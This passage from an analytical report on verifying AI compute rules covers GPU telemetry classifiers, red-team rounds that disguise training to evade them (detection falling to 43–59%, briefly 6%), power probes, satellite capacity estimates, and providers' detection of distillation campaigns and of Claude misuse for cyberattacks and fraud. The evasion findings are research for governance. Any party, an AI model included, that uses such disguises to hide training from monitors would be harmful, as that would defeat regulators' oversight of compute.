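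The paper's counts of distinct programs are also inconsistent, although its counts of runs add up. The text gives a total of 162 programs, but a breakdown in the text adds up to 152 and a table adds up to 149. The breakdown and the table differ because the breakdown lists 19 non-AI programs and the table lists 16. These discrepancies hardly affect the accuracy figures, but on any count the experiments covered fewer than twenty kinds of non-AI work, and a large cloud company's customers run far more.

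The results on unfamiliar hardware look very good. Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for eight models, and for the B200 it was 99.4% according to the text and 99.8% according to the table. This test was easier than it sounds, because the classifier had probably been fitted on many of the same programs running on other chips. Variety in the data also mattered. Classifiers fitted on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need sample readings from several kinds of data-centre hardware, which is not hard to arrange.

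More detailed measurement is possible, but it can add a lot of overhead. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for finding problems in code, to read a chip's internal performance counters and check the size of a model during inference. This would let a customer confirm that a service runs a model as large as advertised, or let a regulator confirm that a model is no larger than its developer declared. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests claimed sizes of 75% and 125% of a model's true size on an H100 and two consumer chips.

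Rahman and Tajdari report that this approach is 87 to 93% accurate and adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. No data centre could run that way continuously. The slowdown matters less for spot checks, and the published tests of a model's minimum size generate only two tokens each. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, who check a model's size rather than look for training.

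### Disguised training

Heim and colleagues had proposed that cloud companies use classifiers, but a customer with something to hide would try to evade them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore alternated between the roles of customer and cloud company for five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training, tested them, and then refitted the classifier with the new examples. They ended up with 20 families of disguise.

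A classifier trained only on honest jobs did badly against some families of disguise. It detected 0% of the jobs in one family but 100% in several others. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A real evader may invent a new disguise, so in the test closest to real use, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on all the families except one and then tested it on that one.

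| Disguises the classifier had not seen | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| All 20 families, average | 92.2% |
| The 18 families devised without inside knowledge, average | 95.2% |
| The hardest of those 18 | 59.1% |
| The 4 families that used several chips | 99.6–100% |
| The 2 families devised with inside knowledge | 87.4% and 42.6% |

The averages give every family equal weight, so they apply to an adversary who picks a disguise at random. A competent adversary would test several disguises and use the best one. The lowest rates matter most against that adversary, at 59% for an outsider and 43% for someone who knows how the classifier works.

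The inside-knowledge figures come from the fifth round, when the attackers could examine the classifier. At first they reduced detection to as little as 6%, but the rates in the table are for a classifier refitted on other attacks of the same kind. The often-quoted range of "43–87%" is a pair of averages, one over three variants and one over eight, so individual attempts may have done better or worse.

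Rahman and Tajdari call this round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. They have published their own classifier and invited people to try to defeat it, which is good research practice, but a regulator who adopted the published version would face adversaries with inside knowledge from the first day. The regulator could refit the classifier on secret readings, though nobody knows how much protection that would give. Rahman and Tajdari ran only one round with inside knowledge and say more are needed to find out whether such an attacker can always win.

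The multi-chip results are more encouraging for governance, because all frontier training uses many chips. On machines with up to eight data-centre chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the constant exchange of data between chips working on the same model, which gives an evader more to hide. This is plausible, but they also say the classifier recognised traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between Nvidia chips, and none of the nine readings measures that traffic. The classifier could only have detected it indirectly, through its effects on power or utilisation. The attackers in these four families also lacked the inside knowledge that most weakened detection on single chips.

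Even a successful disguise slows training, because the chip spends time on other things. Rahman and Tajdari think the slowdown would be prohibitive at frontier scale, but they leave measuring it to future work. Gargiulo and Kulp measured it for four disguises of their own, which cut the rate of training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days. That is a serious delay for a company racing its competitors, but it might not stop a government, and even the longest of these runs would finish well within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist took as an evader's deadline.

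### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. The first is a cloud company's customer, who controls the programs running on the chips but not the underlying machine, so the company can collect the readings itself. The results above apply directly to this case.

The second kind owns the data centre and faces an outside regulator. Here the evader does not need a clever disguise, because it could report false readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. No improvement to the classifier would help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on three safeguards built into the hardware:

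1. The monitor reads the values from a source that the operator cannot alter.
2. The chip signs the readings with a key stored in hardware, in a way that makes old readings useless.
3. The machine proves that it is running the approved monitoring software, with the approved classifier.

The experiments tested none of these safeguards. They did check that the chip's power readings are accurate when nobody tampers with them, by comparing them with readings from a cheap smart plug powering the desktop computer. For ordinary jobs, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. Some of the disguises also made the rest of the computer work much harder. The wall reading exceeded the chip's by 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but by 180 to 230 watts for those disguises. A second meter outside the chip can therefore expose some evasion that the chip's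 own readings do not reveal.

Gargiulo and Kulp took that idea further by using none of the chip's own readings. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, another Nvidia data-centre chip, and measured the current about ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. In 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, a random forest classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Accuracy was still almost 95% with only about 38,000 readings a second.

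They made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had been trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth. An additional rule raised the last figure to at least 98%, but they wrote it specifically to catch that disguise, so the improvement does not show how well the method would detect a new one. They also set the rule's threshold so that it produced no false alarms on their own recordings, but it did produce some on recordings they had held back.

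Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that faster measurement makes evasion harder, and compare their 48 to 88% with the 42.6% that Rahman and Tajdari report for a similar disguise. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different chips, programs and recording lengths. Gargiulo and Kulp also give Rahman and Tajdari's average for unseen disguises as 98.2%, which is the overall accuracy; the correct figure is 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover only the stage in which a model processes a prompt, not the stage in which it generates an answer. This allowed a closely matched comparison with training, but it omits much of what a commercial service does.

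An inspector who owns the probe does not have to trust the operator's software. The inspector must still get the probe into the building and prevent tampering, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect would require new regulation and probably continuous on-site monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies a similar idea to a data centre's network cables, proposing taps that do not need a processor trusted by both sides.

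*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Saleh Monfared and colleagues, makes the most pessimistic assumption: the operator may have tampered with both the host computer and the chip, so no reading from either is reliable. The paper instead proposes giving the chip problems to solve and timing the answers, which come late if the chip is busy with something else.

One of their tests fills most of an H100 chip's memory with 60 gigabytes of random data. At unpredictable moments, the inspector sends a question that the chip can answer quickly only if the data is still there. When the researchers moved the data to the host computer's memory, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer, which was easy to detect. Running a model with 72 billion parameters on the same chip forced part of the data out and caused a similar delay.

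This shows that a chip is busy but not what it is doing. The only AI jobs that Monfared and colleagues ran alongside their tests were inference, so they have no evidence that training looks any different. They do not report false-positive or false-negative rates. Their other three tests run continuously, which uses extra power and slows legitimate work. The memory test uses little power but occupies memory that a large model would need. It seems best suited to an agreement that requires certain chips to stand idle, because any heavy use would then be a violation regardless of its purpose.

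| Experiment | What it can identify | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Whether a chip is training a model | The chip's standard readings and the software that collects them |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether a running model is about the declared size | The chip's internal counters and the software that collects them |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Whether a chip is doing training, inference or non-AI work | A probe that the inspector owns and has kept secure |
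| Monfared and colleagues | Whether a chip is busy | The timing of answers, and knowledge of how fast the chip should be |

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe is the most promising of the four methods for a developer with its own data centres or a state checking a rival, but they have tried it on only one chip.

### From eight chips to a data centre

No experiment in this group used more than eight chips at once. The largest model that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters, and their runs lasted minutes. A frontier run is far bigger and longer, and its chips are spread across many machines connected by a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari reasonably expect training to remain distinctive at that scale because it requires so much communication. But long runs also include failures, restarts and pauses to save progress, which a five-minute experiment would rarely capture.

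The mix of work would also be different in real data centres. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, or routine data processing, both of which are common there. Their training runs also included no reinforcement learning, which mixes inference with training. A classifier that judges 30 seconds at a time might correctly label such a job as inference in one window and training in the next.

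All the chips in these experiments came from Nvidia. AI chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have comparable readings, but none of these studies checked whether a classifier would work on them. Rahman and Tajdari built all their disguises with PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and did not test what an adversary with more specialised skills could do.

Scale does help the inspector in one respect, because a large hidden run gives a detector many chances. In the accounting example from the previous section, 75 million chip-hours were unexplained, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed about 69 million. Suppose that the unexplained hours contained such a run, and that it used the disguise with the lowest average detection rate, 42.6%. If that rate applied evenly to chip-hours, the classifier would flag

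0.426 × 69 million ≈ 29 million chip-hours,

compared with a little over two million if all the unexplained work were innocent. The inspector could easily tell the difference, even though the classifier missed more than half of the hidden training. But the calculation assumes genuine readings and error rates that hold up in a real data centre. It also assumes that the developer stops improving the disguise at the average of three laboratory attempts, when a developer planning a run of this size would have good reason to continue.

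A correct label of "training" also doesn't show whether a run broke any rule, because the label doesn't indicate the run's size. The classifier applies the same label to training a small image-recognition model on a laptop, making a minor adjustment to an existing language model, and training a frontier model. At the earlier estimate of 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, all of Rahman and Tajdari's experiments together used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/600,000 of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

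## Observation from outside: finding data centres and estimating their capacity

An inspector must know where the chips are before any of the laboratory methods can be useful. People without site access can often locate large data centres, because the buildings are enormous and most of the cooling equipment is outdoors. Epoch AI keeps a public database of such findings. Its latest overview covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of "IT power", the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50%.

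### Pictures and paperwork

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Satellite images also show when builders clear the land, put on the roof and install the cooling. Drones with thermal cameras can help establish whether a finished site is running.

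The search usually starts with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or an entry in another database. For example, Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through images of the county for recently cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

Documents provide some of the information missing from the images. US operators normally need an air permit for backup diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Grid operators report large new connections, and building contractors sometimes describe their projects. Epoch AI also uses chip sales. If it knows which chips a company was buying, it assumes that they went into service about three months later and infers what a new building probably contains.

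All of these records can mislead. Permits describe plans, which change, and some of the largest sites have backup generators for only part of their load. Grid records miss electricity that a company generates for itself. For example, Colossus 2 in Memphis, one of the largest sites, gets power from a former power station across the state line in Mississippi, according to Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects.

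To turn a picture into megawatts, Epoch AI uses a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Then

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. For one building at Google's site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building states the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

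### How Epoch AI reached 946 megawatts

Colossus 2 belongs to the AI business Elon Musk founded as xAI, which his rocket company, SpaceX, bought in early 2026. Epoch AI's database entry, *Colossus 2*, combines satellite and drone images with figures from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document US companies file before selling shares to the public.

| Date | What the images showed | What SpaceX disclosed | Estimated IT power |
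|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing | – | 0 |
| October 2025 | Batteries and gas turbines in place, after 121 chillers in September | 110,000 B200 chips, 210 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | One large array of cooling fans working, another half built | 110,000 B300 chips, 220 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, turbines for about 900 MW | At least 220,000 more B300s, over 400 MW | 946 MW |

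SpaceX's three power figures add up to 830 megawatts. Epoch AI takes them to cover the chips and their servers. Adding Epoch AI's standard 14% allowance for other computing equipment gives 946 megawatts.

The headline figure for IT power comes mainly from SpaceX, and the images serve as a check. SpaceX had said it expected to complete the last expansion, and Epoch AI concluded from the cooling and turbines that it had done so. The cooling implies IT power about 10% below the headline figure, and the turbines imply about 5% below. That is decent agreement for evidence of this kind, but it isn't close enough to confirm the figure to three digits.

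The images were more useful in January 2026, when Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that satellite imagery showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power at the time was lower, at 239 megawatts, because the owner had installed cooling for chips that were not yet running. Visible cooling is therefore better evidence of the maximum IT power a site could support than of the power it is using.

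Epoch AI says 80% of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 946 megawatts, that means a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. This margin is an average across the database, and it is probably narrower for a site with a detailed company filing.

The estimate is also going out of date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site in Indiana at 1,037. A later edition of Epoch AI's overview puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which makes it the largest again. Such changes are routine because, by Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

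### From megawatts to a number of chips

An analyst may have the estimate of 946 megawatts but not know which chips the site uses. Removing the 14% allowance leaves 830 megawatts for the servers. SpaceX's filing also gives a power figure for each type of chip. Its first Memphis cluster, Colossus 1, started with 100,000 H100s on 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The same division gives about 1.9 kilowatts for a B200 and 2.0 for a B300, both newer Nvidia chips.

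| Type of chip | At 676 MW (low) | At 946 MW | At 1,324 MW (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 456,000 | 638,000 | 894,000 |
| B200 | 310,000 | 435,000 | 609,000 |
| B300 | 296,000 | 415,000 | 581,000 |

The site could hold between about 300,000 and 900,000 chips. SpaceX's counts add up to at least 440,000, close to the middle of the range for the newer chips. This is a weak test, however, because the counts and the 946-megawatt figure come from the same filing.

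Even a published chip count can be ambiguous. SpaceX counts "GB200 processors", but Nvidia uses "GB200" for a unit that contains two B200 chips. In Epoch AI's experience, such industry counts usually refer to single chips. Interpreting the figure as a count of two-chip units would double the total.

Cooling adds uncertainty if the analyst starts from the grid connection. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.2 times its IT power for companies like Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others. A 1,000-megawatt connection would then leave 833 or 714 megawatts for computing, enough for about 365,000 or 313,000 B300s.

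An analyst who estimates a site's capacity from a meter reading has to allow for idle capacity. According to Epoch AI, data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average because of maintenance and idle time. An average draw of 600 megawatts could therefore come from a site with a capacity of 750 to 1,000 megawatts.

The number of chips is also a poor guide to computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. A 946-megawatt site could power either 638,000 H100s or 435,000 B200s, but the H100s would have little more than half the computing power of the B200s.

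None of this changes whether a site this large could cross a reporting threshold. Even the weakest combination in the table, 456,000 H100s, would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week at the training speeds used in the earlier examples. An authority could safely conclude that the site is capable of a reportable run, but it would not know whether one had taken place.

### Checking the estimates

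Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports this criticism. Its author, who had contributed to Epoch AI's database, agrees that satellites cannot observe chips indoors, but defends the images as a check on construction and a source of broad capacity estimates. The wide range in the chip table suggests that Heim and Pilz were right about chip counts, but they look too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling.

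Epoch AI has compared its power estimates with known facilities. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and it describes its estimates as near-perfect in both. In other cases it used a different reference, such as a power figure calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's results were 77% to 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was larger before the adjustment. Product specifications suggest the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

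The estimate for Colossus 2 is closer to a prediction. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported 119 chillers on the site in August 2025 and put their capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 of the new chips. SpaceX's filing later gave 210 megawatts and 110,000 chips. The figures match closely, but Musk had been posting about the site, so the analysts may not have relied on chillers alone.

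Results are less precise elsewhere. Cooling-based estimates for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, which gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Its worst published mistake was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the error because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size, so a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

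Nobody appears to have published a blind test, in which analysts estimate the capacity of a set of sites before learning the true values. There is no good measure of how often analysts fail to find a site. Most known facilities belong to companies that announce their projects and file permits, so success with these sites is weak evidence that the same methods would work against a government trying to hide one.

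### What the evidence can establish

Outside observation can establish that a large site exists and roughly how much power it can use. It is also good evidence of when construction happens, often better than the owner's statements. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

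Once a site is finished, there is much less to see. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to following ongoing operations, because the remaining visible changes are mostly things like parked cars. A thermal camera could show that the chips are hot, but not whether they are being used for training or inference, since both heat them.

Images are equally poor evidence of who uses a site. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes a June image that showed no major changes there since February apart from some solar panels, so outsiders knew about the new user only because of the contract. No such contract is public for the site in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

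Whether a photograph can prove a breach depends on what the rule limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 in April 2025, when xAI had permits for 15. The Federation calls this a clear violation. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The photographs were strong evidence because the permits limited the number of turbines, which can be counted from the air. If a rule instead limits the FLOP in a training run, there is nothing comparable to photograph.

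### Smaller and shared sites

Epoch AI's database concentrates on sites that will reach roughly 100 megawatts of IT power, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Smaller sites are harder to find and may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. But a 100-megawatt site is already large for regulatory purposes, since it could hold about 44,000 B300s, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under a month. The slow run that Seferis and Fist worry about, spread over 18 months, would need only about 7 megawatts.

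Shared buildings create a different problem, because the cooling on the roof serves every tenant. Globaia, whose map draws on Epoch AI's records, lists a 17-megawatt xAI cluster at an Atlanta site run by QTS, which leases data-centre space. An analyst who saw only the building could not tell how much of it was xAI's. The cluster is small compared with what xAI has in Memphis, but at the same training speeds it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over eight months.

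Large sites can also be difficult to assess. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power. Outside the United States, fewer permits may be available, and in China substations are often inside buildings. These difficulties matter most for treaty inspectors, who cannot rely on public announcements to tell them where to look.

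By comparing its database with estimated chip sales, Epoch AI calculates that it had located 46% of the world's AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in older or smaller data centres that the database leaves out by design, but it is impossible to tell from the sales figures how much is in those and how much is in hidden sites.

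## Providers' records: what monitoring of model access has found

Copying a model by distillation requires accounts with access to it, but not a data centre large enough to photograph. The model's developer receives every request those accounts send. Since February 2026, American developers have published what they found when they searched such requests for signs of copying. In the largest case, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models over three months to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. An exchange is one request and the model's response.

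Chip monitoring would probably not reveal this kind of copying, because training on another model's outputs can use far less compute than a reporting threshold. If each of those exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens of useful text, a hundred H100s could train a 30-billion-parameter model on all of it in about 16 days.

### Linking accounts to one operator

A company that sells access to a model knows how each customer signed up and paid, which internet addresses the requests come from, when they arrive and what they contain. All of this can look normal for a single account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look suspicious.

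The number of requests per account is a weak signal, because a large network can spread its requests across many accounts. In June 2026 Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to almost 25,000 accounts, an average of about 26 a day for each account. A busy programmer could easily exceed that. In July OpenAI found 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, or about four each, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. A usage limit loose enough for ordinary customers would probably have caught few of these accounts.

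Developers link accounts by looking for what they have in common. Anthropic connected a group of accounts to DeepSeek partly because they shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing. OpenAI started from one pattern in the prompts, searched for related ones, and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users.

A single link of this kind proves little, because colleagues may share an internet address and a company card, and many people copy prompts from the same websites. The evidence is much stronger when several unrelated links connect the same accounts. But neither company has published a recall or false-positive rate for its methods, so outsiders can't tell how many campaigns they miss or how many innocent customers they ban.

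### From a cluster of accounts to a company

Shared payments and addresses point to whoever set up a group of accounts. That may be a reseller, so an account's membership in the group is poor evidence of who the end customer is. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but commercial proxy services provide it. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi.

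Anthropic relied on more specific evidence to name the laboratories. It used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request, to trace activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Metadata also matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The timing of requests in the MiniMax campaign matched that Chinese developer's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all these attributions.

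Anyone copying Claude would want the newest version, so the sudden switch is good evidence of copying but weak evidence that MiniMax was doing it. Metadata that matches named employees is stronger evidence of who was responsible, though somebody could forge it, and employees can act without instructions. OpenAI made a narrower claim about its own case, attributing a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot and saying it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor.

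A model's developer usually can't see what customers do with its answers, but some customers revealed this through their own use of the model. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to score and filter training data. Similar evidence may be the basis for Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used the copied material in three named generations of its Qwen models, although Anthropic doesn't say what its evidence is.

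Other copying leaves no such evidence in a provider's records. SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations were ordinary use and would look that way in Anthropic's records, which would not show the sale because it took place elsewhere.

### Three disclosures

Anthropic first published figures on 23 February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A letter of 10 June to two US senators accused Alibaba and gave a second set of figures, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported. The September report gave totals for five laboratories, about 190 million exchanges in all. It also described activity by SenseTime and MiniMax without counting it. The last column of the table divides each total by the length of its period.

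| Disclosed | Laboratory | Exchanges (at least) | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | – |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | – |
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | – |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
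| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The figures do not establish that copying grew twelvefold between February and September, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many weeks or months the February figures cover, and the September periods range from two weeks to three months. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Comparing daily rates is also misleading if Anthropic picked DeepSeek's busiest fortnight.

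The two Alibaba figures also overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Of the 45 days in the June letter, 36 fall within the period of the September report. At the letter's average rate, those 36 days would account for about 23 million exchanges. That would leave 128 million for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.3 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later recognised traffic from May that it had missed, or both. The first explanation is possible because Anthropic says that use peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic also strengthened its classifiers during the year, which could explain why it recognised the May traffic only later.

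The account counts are also hard to compare. The letter cites almost 25,000 accounts. The September report describes two main pools but gives a size only for the first, nearly 5,000 accounts.

An "exchange" can also mean several different things. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Most of Zhipu's exchanges served to clean up material it had already collected. The totals are only a rough guide to how much capability anyone obtained, because a laboratory can learn far more from a few well-chosen answers than from a million routine ones.

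Some real growth is still likely. At its average rate from May to July, Alibaba would have matched the entire February total in about ten days. Traffic could have stayed flat only if Anthropic had overlooked an enormous amount of it in February.

### Misuse of a model without copying it

Account records can also expose customers who want a model's help with something harmful. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude to carry out cyberattacks with little human direction. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was working in the same way.

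The content of the requests matters more in these cases than their number. One suspected Russian espionage group used Claude throughout its operations, and Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked or planned to attack. Outsiders could confirm part of this because the attacks left traces on other people's systems. Microsoft had published a report on one of the group's methods in July. Distillation leaves no comparable traces, and apart from the copier and its intermediaries, usually only the developer making the accusation sees the traffic.

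Content can also be ambiguous. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considered adversarial, it found about 35 biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, deceiving at least 25,000 users. The instructions resembled those of a normal role-playing service, and the fraud was not visible in any single conversation.

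An account's registered owner may be a victim as well. Criminals who had stolen one company's access key used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks at sign-up would have correctly identified the wrong party. (No such question arises over unauthorised actions by a developer's own agents, since the developer is the account holder.)

### Bans, identity checks and restricted access

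A developer can act on its own findings without anyone else's permission. By the time of its February disclosure, Anthropic had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent customers had used most. By September its systems could require proof of identity from suspicious accounts and ban those that did not provide it. Anthropic had also moved from banning accounts one at a time to attributing whole networks to an organisation and acting against them together. OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, tightened sign-up controls, and said that by 28 July it had fully disrupted the cluster it had identified.

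Bans did not end the activity. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all appear in both the February and the September disclosures. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to the second. In May 2026, Anthropic also banned the accounts of a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new names.

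Making a model harder to exploit may work better than pursuing the accounts that exploit it, though it can shift the copying to another developer's models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on copying the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards had degraded the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because its employees judged their safeguards to be weaker.

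The strongest protection against distillation is to withhold a model from the public. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. This is consistent with restricted access being effective, but restricting access also means giving up most of the model's possible customers.

Some evidence suggests that these measures delayed a competitor. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter as saying that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly held up Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5. This is thin support, particularly as new US limits on rented chips arrived in the same month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the effect to be real but limited. In VOA's *US curbs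 on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), he said that blocking distillation mainly affects the refinement of models between major releases, while the large training runs behind flagships depend more on computing power.

### What governments did with the findings

Anthropic and OpenAI gave information to the US government, which responded mostly by making its own accusations. In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to PC Gamer, the White House planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare, a national-security publication, doubted the plan would worry China's AI labs.

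On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). An advisory warns potential victims but does not penalize the companies it names.

According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, Anthropic urged Congress in its June letter to limit China's access to advanced computing power and to clarify antitrust law so that American laboratories could share what they know about distillation. Heim and colleagues had expected compute providers to face the same antitrust problem. Existing export controls were little help because, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, they did not cover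 unauthorised distillation.

By early December 2026 there appears to have been no public sanction, lawsuit or new statute aimed at the distillation itself. On 23 November the Commerce Department did put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on its Entity List, which bars a company from buying AI chips and other advanced US technology without a licence. But the reason it gave was a risk that Apex and six other companies would divert chips to unauthorised users. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the listing described no specific violation by Apex. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to pursue all legal avenues.

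A company can challenge a formal measure of this kind in court. Alibaba had already challenged its place on a Pentagon list of companies said to support the Chinese military, and in late October a US judge ruled in its favour and blocked some of the restrictions. No court has examined Anthropic's figures in the same way, because naming a company in a report does not start a legal process.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

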